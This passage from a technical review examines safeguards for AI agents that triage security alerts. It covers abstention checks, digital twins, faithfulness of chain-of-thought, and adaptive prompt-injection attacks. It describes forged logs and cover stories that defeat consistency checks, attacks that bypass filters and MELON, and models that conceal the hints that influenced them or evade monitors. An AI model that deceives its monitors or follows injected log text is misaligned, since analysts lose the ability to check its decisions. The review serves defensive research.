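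Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) developed this check in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* to catch hallucinations, outputs that look plausible but are wrong. They call an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time left until recovery. Examples include patching a flaw that does not exist, shutting down an unrelated machine, and blocking the company's own gateway.

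### From candidates to a decision

The framework, published in February, plans one action at a time:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions taken so far, then proposes several next actions.
2. For each proposal, the same model predicts how long the rest of the recovery would take.
3. A program measures how closely the predictions agree. If they agree closely enough, it selects the action with the shortest predicted time.
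4. If they don't, the program abstains and seeks outside feedback on the action it would have chosen. The feedback can come from a security expert or from a digital twin, a working copy of the network where a program can try the action safely.
5. The program adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes new actions.

The process ends when the model judges that recovery is complete. It produces a plan for a human operator, though Hammar and colleagues suggest that the same method could work for automated response with a stricter threshold.

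### The consistency function

The program scores the agreement between the predictions as

*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) × Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²)

*N* is the number of candidates, *Tᵢ* is the predicted time left after candidate *i*, and *T̄* is the average of the predictions. The sum runs over all the candidates, so dividing it by *N* gives the variance. The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and falls toward 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the positive constant *β*. The program acts only if *λ* is greater than a threshold *γ*.

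In the experiments, *N* was 3, and *β* and *γ* were both 0.9. The researchers measured time as the number of actions still needed. In the health-check case, the model might propose isolating the server, blocking the outside address or stopping the unfamiliar program. The table shows three possible sets of predictions.

| Predicted actions left | Average | Variance | *λ* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
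| 11, 11.2, 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.027 | 0.98 | Isolate the server |
| 10, 12, 11 | 11 | 0.667 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | 61.7 | 2,206 | About 0 | Abstain |

The second and third rows use numbers from the paper, which presents 10, 12 and 11 as similar estimates. Those estimates would still fail the threshold used in the experiments, which requires a variance below about 0.12. If the model predicts only whole numbers, all three predictions must match exactly to pass, because even 11, 11 and 12 fail with a score of 0.82.

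The function compares predicted times, not the actions or the reasons for them. "Isolate the web server" and "block the gateway" would score 1 if the model predicted the same time for both, even though they imply that the attack is coming from different places. One useful action and two useless ones could score close to 0, even though the program would pick the useful one. A model that always predicted the same number would always pass, much as Canale's trained model did with its confidence limit. A SOC could use a different function, perhaps one that also requires services to stay available, and the guarantee described next would still apply.

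### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal abstention, a statistical method that uses past mistakes to limit how often the program acts on new ones. Hammar and colleagues gave the model example incidents and checked its proposals by hand. They collected *n* = 100 sets of candidates in which the program would have chosen a hallucinated action, then calculated *λ* for each set.

Let *κ* be the highest acceptable probability of acting on such a set. The method sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *κ*), rounded up. With 100 scores and *κ* = 0.05, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th score. If a new hallucinated set comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 101st when ranked with the other 100, so the probability that it exceeds the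 threshold is at most 5/101, just under 5%.

The guarantee requires the calibration sets and the new set to be independent draws from the same distribution. It limits how often the program acts when its preferred action is hallucinated, not the share of executed actions that are hallucinated. For example, if the preferred action is hallucinated in 90 of 100 cases, about 4.5 of those (5%) could pass. If half of the other ten also pass, nearly half of the actions the program carries out are hallucinated, even though the guarantee holds.

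It also covers only one set of candidates, but the loop may generate several before acting. If three independent bad sets each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one passed. Feedback should improve the later sets, but it also changes the prompt, so those sets may no longer resemble the calibration data.

A second proof, by Hammar and colleagues, limits the expected regret of a model that learns from feedback. Regret is the total benefit lost over *K* rounds because the model preferred something other than the best action. Its expected value is at most *C*√(|*A*| *K* ln *K*), where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *C* is a constant. This bound grows more slowly than *K*, so the average expected loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model prefers each action exactly as often as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would consider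 it the best, and that feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of the action's benefit. The experiments used written comments instead of numerical feedback, so the proof does not explain why regret levelled off after eight rounds.

### Results on recorded incidents

The researchers tested the framework on 25 incidents from four public datasets of recorded attacks, including ransomware, denial of service and multi-stage intrusions. The datasets contained no response plans, so the researchers wrote the correct plans by hand. A full recovery meant containing the attack, establishing its scope, preserving evidence, removing the attacker's access, preventing a repeat and restoring services.

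The framework used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers had trained on past incidents. It needed 12.02 actions on average, about a quarter fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models from 2025. The other two were OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1. The three larger models apparently received no feedback on their proposals, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do in the same feedback loop.

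Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. Without either the outcome predictions or learning from feedback, recovery took 21 actions instead of 12. The framework asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. If an analyst supplied the feedback, about half the interruptions would waste their time.

### Predicting the next alerts

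An agent can also check its understanding of an attack by predicting what the security tools will report next. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, a paper by Gao, Hammar and Li for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes an agent that starts with a hypothesis about the type of attack. The agent proposes three actions, simulates three recoveries starting with each one, and chooses the action that scores best on average. It also predicts the type and priority of the alerts that should follow. If the real alerts differ markedly from the prediction, GPT-5.2 revises the hypothesis and the agent plans again.

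Suppose the agent in the health-check case stops the unfamiliar program and predicts that the alerts about regular connections will end. If the alerts continue, the agent has missed something, perhaps a second copy of the program. A detection system produces these alerts from traffic after the action, so they give the agent information that was in neither its original prompt nor its predictions.

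The agent is based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The main baseline was the earlier method in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), which picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery but never abstains. The test gave a penalty of one for each useful action, two for each superfluous action, and 20 for a failed recovery. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were useful.

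| Agent or model | Average recovery cost |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 10.3 |
| Agent that never revises its hypothesis | 12.62 |
| Agent without planning | 16.2 |
| Agent without training on incidents | 20.87 |
| Earlier method, without abstention | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 |

Gao and colleagues claim recovery up to 23% faster than frontier models, but that figure matches the gap to the earlier method, and the gap to Gemini is 36%. Gemini's score is the same to two decimal places as in the abstention paper, so Gao and colleagues may have reused the old result instead of having GPT-5.2 judge Gemini's plans. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its hypotheses and then graded the agent's actions.

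Comparing predicted with observed alerts helped less than training or planning did. Gao and colleagues think this is because most of the test incidents needed only about five actions. A more basic limitation is that recorded logs do not change when an agent acts. The paper describes comparing the alerts predicted for each suspected type of attack with alerts already in the recording, so the results are weak evidence about whether the agent can predict the consequences of its own actions.

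The model also predicted alerts poorly during normal activity. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real alerts they covered, was 0.57 for normal activity and between 0.74 and 0.88 for four common attack patterns. This is a serious weakness for a SOC, where most alerts are false alarms. Planning the response to one incident took about 20 minutes.

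### When a forged log makes the candidates agree

Neither the abstention paper nor the symposium paper tested its check against an attacker who writes text for the model to read. Both checks are meant to catch invented or erratic plans, but an injected log can lead the model to produce a consistent plan.

In the gateway case, the model reads forged entries that implicate the gateway. It might propose isolating the gateway, blocking its address or restricting its traffic, and predict that each would leave five actions to complete. The score would be 1, so the program would act without requesting feedback. The three proposals are consistent, but they all rest on the same false evidence. Majority voting did not help the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, even with accurate logs.

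Generating more candidates would not solve this. In their 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best candidate cannot help if all are hallucinated. If each candidate independently has a probability *h* of being hallucinated, all *N* are hallucinated with probability *hᴺ*. For three candidates and *h* = 0.3, this is 2.7%. But *h* depends on the logs, and if forged entries raise it to 0.9, the probability rises to 73%.

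The attacker also breaks the conformal threshold's assumption that new cases resemble the calibration data, which came from ordinary incidents where hallucinated plans rarely scored above 0.9. An attacker can look for log text that makes bad plans score higher, and the 5% limit no longer applies to those cases. A SOC could add injected logs to the calibration data, but this would cover only similar attacks. It could also stop the program from ever acting. If just five of the 100 calibration sets contained three identical predictions, the threshold would be 1, which no score can exceed.

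A cover story might end the process even earlier. The framework stops when the model judges the task complete, and it doesn't check that judgement for consistency. In the experiments, the prompt stated that a security incident had occurred. A triage agent has to decide whether one has occurred, and if it accepts the health-check story, it may never propose a response.

Comparing alerts also has weaknesses. An agent misled by the health-check story will predict that the connections will continue, because a real health check would also repeat. They do continue, so the comparison doesn't expose the false explanation. In the gateway case, the intruder could pause the suspicious traffic after the agent blocks the gateway, which would make the block look successful. Even if the alerts expose the mistake, the company is already offline. GPT-5.2 also receives the original logs when it revises the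 hypothesis, so its input includes the intruder's text too.

Agreement would be better evidence if the candidates were based on different data sources, an approach neither paper tested. For example, one candidate could use only the firewall's records and another only the EDR data. The program would then compare the targets of the proposed actions instead of the predicted recovery times. If only the candidate based on the captured server's logs targeted the gateway, the program would send the case to an analyst.

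### Testing responses in a digital twin

The abstention framework gets feedback from a digital twin only when the predictions disagree, so an attacker who makes them agree also avoids that check. A SOC could close this gap by testing every proposed action in the twin.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) tests this approach on a small network with five servers. The agent recovered from about 90% of incidents, compared with 50% to 65% for two earlier methods, including the 2025 method that relies on the model's own predictions. The researchers measured recovery in the digital twin, which favours an agent that has already tried its actions there.

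A digital twin can test the explanation of an attack as well as the response to it. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), a model infers the attacker's steps, which are then replayed in a copy of a network with about 33 components. A program compares the affected machines, service states and resulting alerts with reports from the real network. If they differ, the model can revise its account once. This raised the average share of attack steps it identified from 50% to 60% in one scenario and from 76% to 87% in another. In the third, it had already identified all of them.

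This could show that the health-check explanation is wrong. If the company runs no such check, a clean copy of the server should not contact the unfamiliar address, so its traffic would differ from the firewall's records. The copy would have to be built from the company's own configuration files, because a snapshot of the captured server would include the intruder's program, which would make the same connections in the twin.

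Trying the gateway block in a twin could likewise reveal the outage before it happened, but only if someone had programmed the twin to check for it. The system from Gao, Chen and Li checks that the commands run and achieve the intended recovery step, but that does not show that the rest of the company still works. Neither twin study included injected logs. Gao, Li and Hammar warn that a wrong hypothesis about the attack makes their planning less effective, and an intruder who forges logs is trying to cause such a mistake.

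Testing in a twin is also slow. In the 33-component network, planning a full recovery took an average of 80 to 107 minutes, much longer than containment with human review took in Canale's simulation. A SOC might therefore first isolate a captured server under fixed rules, then use the twin for recovery.

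## What an agent's explanation reveals about its decision

An agent's explanation can match its action and still leave out what caused it. Suppose the agent closes the web server's alert because the intruder described the process as an approved health check in its command line. The agent then writes that the connections are small and regular, as monitoring traffic usually is. The explanation supports the closure, but an analyst reading it won't learn that the decision depended on text the intruder wrote.

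*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) follows earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. Consistency requires only that the explanation agree with the action. Neither property guarantees that the decision is right. If the agent had written that it closed the alert because the command line mentions an approved health check, its explanation would have been faithful and consistent. The intruder would still have escaped, but the analyst would have known which claim to check.

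### What injected text can change

Injected text can change an agent's action, its explanation, both, or neither. In the table, an agent that never saw the injected text would keep the alert open and call the connections malicious.

| What the text changes | What the agent does | Checks that could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | Calls the connections malicious but closes the alert | Comparing the explanation with the action |
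| Explanation only | Keeps the alert open but blames the wrong machine | Comparing the explanation with the logs |
| Both | Closes the alert and calls the process an approved health check | Looking up the company's schedule of checks; sometimes, rerunning the agent without the intruder's text |
| Neither | Keeps the alert open and calls the connections malicious | A filter may still report the attempt |

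A false explanation can do harm even when the action is right, because people act on the explanation too. In LevelBlue's demonstration, a planted username made a model blame a payroll workstation, which could send an analyst to the wrong machine. Rules that check only the agent's actions would miss the false explanation.

Text that changes nothing isn't proof of safety either, because the agent may have been wrong already, as Canale's smaller model often was.

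After an incident, a SOC may struggle to tell which of these happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an ordinary log can show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. *AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs such links from tool records and the reasoning an agent writes before each tool call. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that carried over from one session to another, it located the injection more than 85% of the time. It works less well without reasoning records, and it might miss a link if the agent's reasoning never mentions the text that influenced it.

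### When the agent accepts a false premise

An agent that believes the health-check story reasons correctly from the false premise that the process is an approved health check. Approved health checks are harmless, so it concludes that the alert can be closed. Its explanation matches its action, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. A longer or more honest explanation would still match, because the agent would state the same false premise more clearly.

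An analyst or a program can still use a faithful explanation to identify which claim to check against the company's own records. The value of explanations as a safeguard therefore depends on how often they refer to the text that influenced the model.

### Measuring faithfulness with planted hints

Researchers usually test explanations by planting a cue that changes a model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They suggested answers in the prompt, for instance by attributing them to an authority, and found that the suggestions influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them.

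In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out working text (a chain of thought) before they answer. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

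Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted one, the case counts as influenced.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the working text of each influenced case and judges whether it relies on the hint to reach the answer.

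The faithfulness rate, the share of influenced cases in which the judge's verdict is yes, was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rate varied a good deal with the kind of hint, and three of the hints have rough counterparts in a log.

| Planted hint | Similar text in a log | Faithfulness rate |
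|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | The agent has already cleared this traffic | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | An administrator has approved this traffic | 53.9% |
| Tags that appear to contain the answer key | Imitation fields that contain a verdict | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | – | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | – | 79.4% |

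The models were most likely to mention hints that looked like cheating and least likely to mention hints that appealed to trust. This pattern is worrying for a SOC because a cover story also appeals to trust, although exam questions are very different from security alerts.

The rates also depend heavily on how the text is judged. Young's second method first searched the working text for keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Part of the reason is that working text can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which the word search accepts but the judge may call unfaithful. For an analyst, the looser measure may be more relevant, because even a passing mention of the command line shows where to look.

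Results from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed.

### Working text and the final answer

A model may mention a hint in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. The search covered 10,506 cases from the same experiment, and in each case the model had followed a misleading hint.

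| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap was widest for models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its working text contained the words in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 answers did. A SOC that ran this model and stored only its answers would lose nearly every clue of this kind.

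These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The prompt told each model to select one answer, so models that gave no reasons may just have been following the prompt. The search also counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance, especially when a model's working is long. A triage agent that has to fill in a justification field would presumably disclose more than these models did, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

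Two other papers give evidence against relying on the justification field alone. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason to leave something out of an answer, such as Einstein, into a model's working text. Models could follow the planted reason and then not disclose it when explaining the result. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used a hint but denied seeing one.

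### Incomplete explanations

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread across many parts at once, so any readable account has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint might still describe other reasoning that contributed to the answer.

Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. They then tested those explanations in other ways, including replacing the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and making the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. In the unlearning test, at least half of the explanations they could assess from Llama 3.2 3B contained a step that mattered to the answer.

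They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. If *c* of *n* sampled explanations mention it, the probability that at least one of *k* explanations does is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 10 of 100 explanations mention the hint, a single one has a 10% chance of doing so, but a set of 16 has an 84% chance. With a professor's suggestion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at 16 explanations, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra explanations hardly helped.

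Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that a missing hint doesn't mean the rest of an explanation is made up. But when an analyst reads only one explanation and it leaves out the command line, it makes no practical difference whether researchers would call it unfaithful or incomplete. Their sampling result suggests a simple check, in which a program could request several explanations for a closure and search them all for references to attacker-written fields. This might work for a claim that an administrator approved the traffic, which resembles the professor's suggestion, but nobody in these studies tried it on alerts.

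### GPT-6 Astra and newer models

Analysts may be able to learn less from the working text of newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here a second model, can infer something about a model's behaviour from its working text, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer.

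OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter working text, which was also more often empty or nearly empty. The decline mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in two tests. In one of them, on health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the working text gave an "independent-looking rationale". An agent influenced by a cover story could produce a similar explanation.

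Astra's visible behaviour became easier to monitor. In the same health test, its final answers cited the planted material more often than its predecessor's did. But a monitor that could read everything still generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring and Astra sometimes succeeded. But the shorter, less informative reasoning appeared without any such instruction, so a SOC could encounter it in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Those injections used malicious instructions, so a SOC that switches to Astra may face fewer hijacks but have less reasoning to check for signs that the agent has accepted a false explanation.

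Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. They worried more about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, than about Astra itself.

Anthropic's recent assessments are mixed. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour, but an agent that believed the health-check story would also show this consistency between reasoning and behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested or graded, and that its reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

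### What a SOC can read

Most research on faithfulness examines a model's full chain of thought, which customers of the large providers usually don't get. A SOC can get it by running an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return it from the gpt-oss models and notes that the company's hosted models don't offer it. Open models can still be uninformative, and two that Canale trained filled their summaries with a stock sentence.

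A SOC using a hosted model can read at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and customers using current Claude models get it only if they ask for it. OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens from developers, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see them only in summarised form, for safety reasons. A summary that keeps the main argument could still omit a passing mention of the command line.

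The remaining option is to have the agent justify its decision in its answer. Any model can do this, but a SOC has to word the request carefully. Anthropic warns that several current Claude models may refuse prompts that try to draw their internal reasoning into the response. Asking which log fields support the verdict would be safer, and the answer would be easier to check.

### Do explanations help analysts?

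CyberScoop's *Why transparent AI agents matter more than you think* suggests that whether an agent can explain itself may decide whether defenders catch an injection, but it reports no test of this claim. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes a related hope, that a model which reasons step by step will recognise an injected command as an anomaly and reject it. An injected cover story could still mislead such a model because it contains no command to recognise.

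The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that an agent's working text is imperfect but still useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that monitors that could read this text did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. In the health-check case, if the agent wrote that it closed the alert because of the command line, that sentence could be enough to prompt an analyst to look up the schedule and find no such check.

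On the other hand, a fluent explanation may lead people to trust a decision more than they should, which would add to the over-reliance that practitioners described to Thurner and colleagues. In a study described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), six experts rated a tool's explanations of logs between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for interpretability, even though the tool's F1 score for detecting anomalies as they arrived was no higher than 0.45.

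There is little evidence from working SOCs. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explainable-AI tool that saw little use and did not make analysts more accurate. The survey of alert screening also describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common theme, at 31%, was understanding commands, and the intruder in the health-check case wrote the cover story in the commands. The study does not show whether GPT-4's answers misled the analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little research on how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

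Each position could be right about a different kind of explanation. An analyst can check an explanation that cites the command line, but has to take "routine monitoring traffic" on trust. A SOC can encourage checkable explanations by requiring the agent to cite a log field for each reason and using ordinary code to show who could have written that field. The analyst would then see, next to "approved health check", that anyone able to run a program on the server could have typed those words.

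## How the safeguards were tested and what the results cannot show

A SOC considering these safeguards has to judge them mainly by published tests, most of which omit something the SOC needs to know.

### What a convincing test would contain

Test logs should look like those of a working company. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) reports that models were less likely to contain anything when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about its source, so an artificial test can make an agent look more cautious than it would be in real use.

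The test also needs a model that SOCs currently use. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier research and compared the attack success rates it predicted with those they measured. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 depending on the task, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so older results were a poor guide even to which attacks would work best.

The attacker in a test should know how the defence works and be able to revise the text after each failure, because a real intruder may read the product's documentation and practise on a similar model.

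Dismissing a real attack and taking a harmful containment action should both count as failures by the agent. Some definitions of a successful attack on the agent cover only harmful containment. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, defines the attacker's objective as inducing actions beyond those in the user's prompt. A triage agent's prompt tells it to close harmless alerts, so tricking it into closing an alert about a real attack might not count.

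A defence that blocks everything would stop every attack, so the test has to include plenty of ordinary work. The results should include false alarms, delays and the number of cases sent to analysts.

Another team should then repeat the test. Canale has published the code and result files needed to do this. Nguyen published the defence but responsibly withheld details of the attack text, which makes the result harder to check.

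Addington says Agent-Lock still needs to be tested on real incidents reconstructed from public post-mortems, on a second dataset, and on long sequences of actions taken while the company's records are out of date.

### How the main SOC studies compare

The table compares six studies of agents that read security logs or alerts.

| Study | Main model | Logs | Attacker revises text | Counts dismissed attacks | Counts wrong containment | Measures ordinary work |
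|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | gpt-4o-mini | Synthetic | No | Yes | No | No |
| Addington | GPT-4 | Synthetic | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Barnes | GPT-5.2 and three others | Simulated | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Nguyen | One model | From a deployed system | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Tsegai and colleagues | One reference model, plus Qwen3.5 9B | Recorded | No injected text | Yes | No | Yes |
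| Canale | Gemini 4 | Simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate test | Yes |

Addington's tests would detect a missed response only in the clear-threat cases. Barnes reports how often an agent took no containment action but does not penalise the agent for it. Nguyen's abstract does not give enough information to fill in three of the table's columns.

Canale comes closest to a complete test, but he used simulated logs and his attacker saw only the model's verdicts. Only Nguyen attacked a deployed system, and he tested just eight scenarios. Each study's results also come from a single team.

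### Adaptive testing and "The Attacker Moves Second"

The strongest evidence that fixed attacks are a poor test comes from outside the SOC. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

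Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes some text, scores how close it came to fooling the system, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write new ones. The researchers searched for better text in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive.
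- Evolutionary search has a model produce variations on the most successful attempts.
- Human testing relied on an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
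| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden tests the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; 76% to 95% for MELON |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Spotlighting, a method related to field labelling, marks off trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

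Of the 12 safeguards, MELON is the closest to a reasoning-consistency check. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. After the attacker learned this, the search found text that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

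Some of the successful attack text resembled a cover story. One example that got past a filter presented the harmful step as company policy for completing the user's task. Nasr and colleagues point out that a filter can't catch such text without also flagging a lot more legitimate material.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%. A case counted as a human success if at least one person eventually beat it, even if other attempts failed.

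These attackers also had advantages that an intruder may lack. They had ample computing power, and when searching for ways past the filters, they could see each filter's confidence score. An intruder writing into a company's logs may get no feedback. Nasr and colleagues justify these generous conditions by saying they were testing whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to beat. In their view, a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in 24 hours.

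The results are weaker evidence about safeguards outside the model. None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule about which machines an agent may isolate, and CaMeL was not among them. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address users who try to get forbidden content from a model rather than hostile text in logs. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, which can stop unsophisticated attacks.

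### Tests of newer defences

By October 2025, attack research was more advanced than the tests defenders used. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written text. They warn that this gap creates a false sense of security.

Several defences published since then, including AttriGuard, ARGUS and APEX, have done much better against adaptive attackers. But in each case the developers attacked their own defence, and they may not have tried as hard to break it as a rival would. When APEX's developers attacked CaMeL, a competing design, the attack success rate more than doubled.

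The AttriGuard result is more convincing than most because the same team's attack beat MELON in 82% of cases on one model, close to the rate Nasr and colleagues had found on another. The attack was therefore clearly capable of beating a weak defence. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether a defence held because it was strong or because the attack was weak.

The attacker's strength makes a large difference. PIGuard let through 28% of adapted attacks in *AutoDojo* and 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The models and tasks also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. Each rate measures only how well one attacker did, and a better attacker could raise it.

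*ActGuard* (September 2026) hides parts of the agent's history one at a time and measures how much each part made the model prefer an unexpected tool. Its tests covered daily-life, GitHub and shopping tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether it could detect a wrongly closed alert.

### What zero failures mean

Several of the SOC studies report that a defence never failed, but they tested it only a few times. If a defence fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

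*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight trials, the limit is about 31%, because a defence that fails that often would still have a one-in-20 chance of passing all eight.

| Result | Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Canale's adaptive attacker against the complete pipeline | 7 | 35% |
| Nguyen's full defence | 8 | 31% |
| Canale's 25 exposed attacks | 25 | 11% |
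| An invented larger test | 299 | 1% |

The true rates may be far lower than these limits. The tests are simply too small to show it.

Even Nguyen's improvement from three hijacks to none could be luck. If both versions faced the same eight scenarios, only three outcomes changed, all in the defence's favour. If the defence had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would favour the defence one time in eight.

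A safeguard that fails 1% of the time may still be too weak if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an intruder learns from failures but may also lose access after a failed attempt.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks the SOC will face, which hand-picked scenarios are not. The designer of a defence tends to choose attacks they have already thought about, which are the ones the defence is most likely to stop, and no calculation can correct for the attacks left out of the trials.

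Canale's first result had no lost attacks, but four were lost when three new worlds were added in the same simulator. A real company could differ from the original test conditions much more than those worlds did.

Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. Shah reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands word for word in 160 trials, with an upper limit of 2.3% on the rate (two-sided 95% interval). But the 160 trials were 32 commands tested five times each. If the model always gives the same response to the same command, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit based on 32 trials is about 11%. The right limit is probably between the two.

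A small test can still be enough to reject a defence, though a SOC needs far more evidence to trust one. Google's Model Armor caught none of Shah's 32 hidden commands, which would be very unlikely if it could catch even a quarter of such attacks.

### When real attacks are rare

A check that performs well in a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in a SOC. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and an attacker has manipulated one of them. Suppose also that a reasoning-consistency check detects 90% of manipulated decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

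| | Decisions a day | Flagged on average |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 1 | 0.9 |
| Not manipulated | 999 | 49.95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50.85 |

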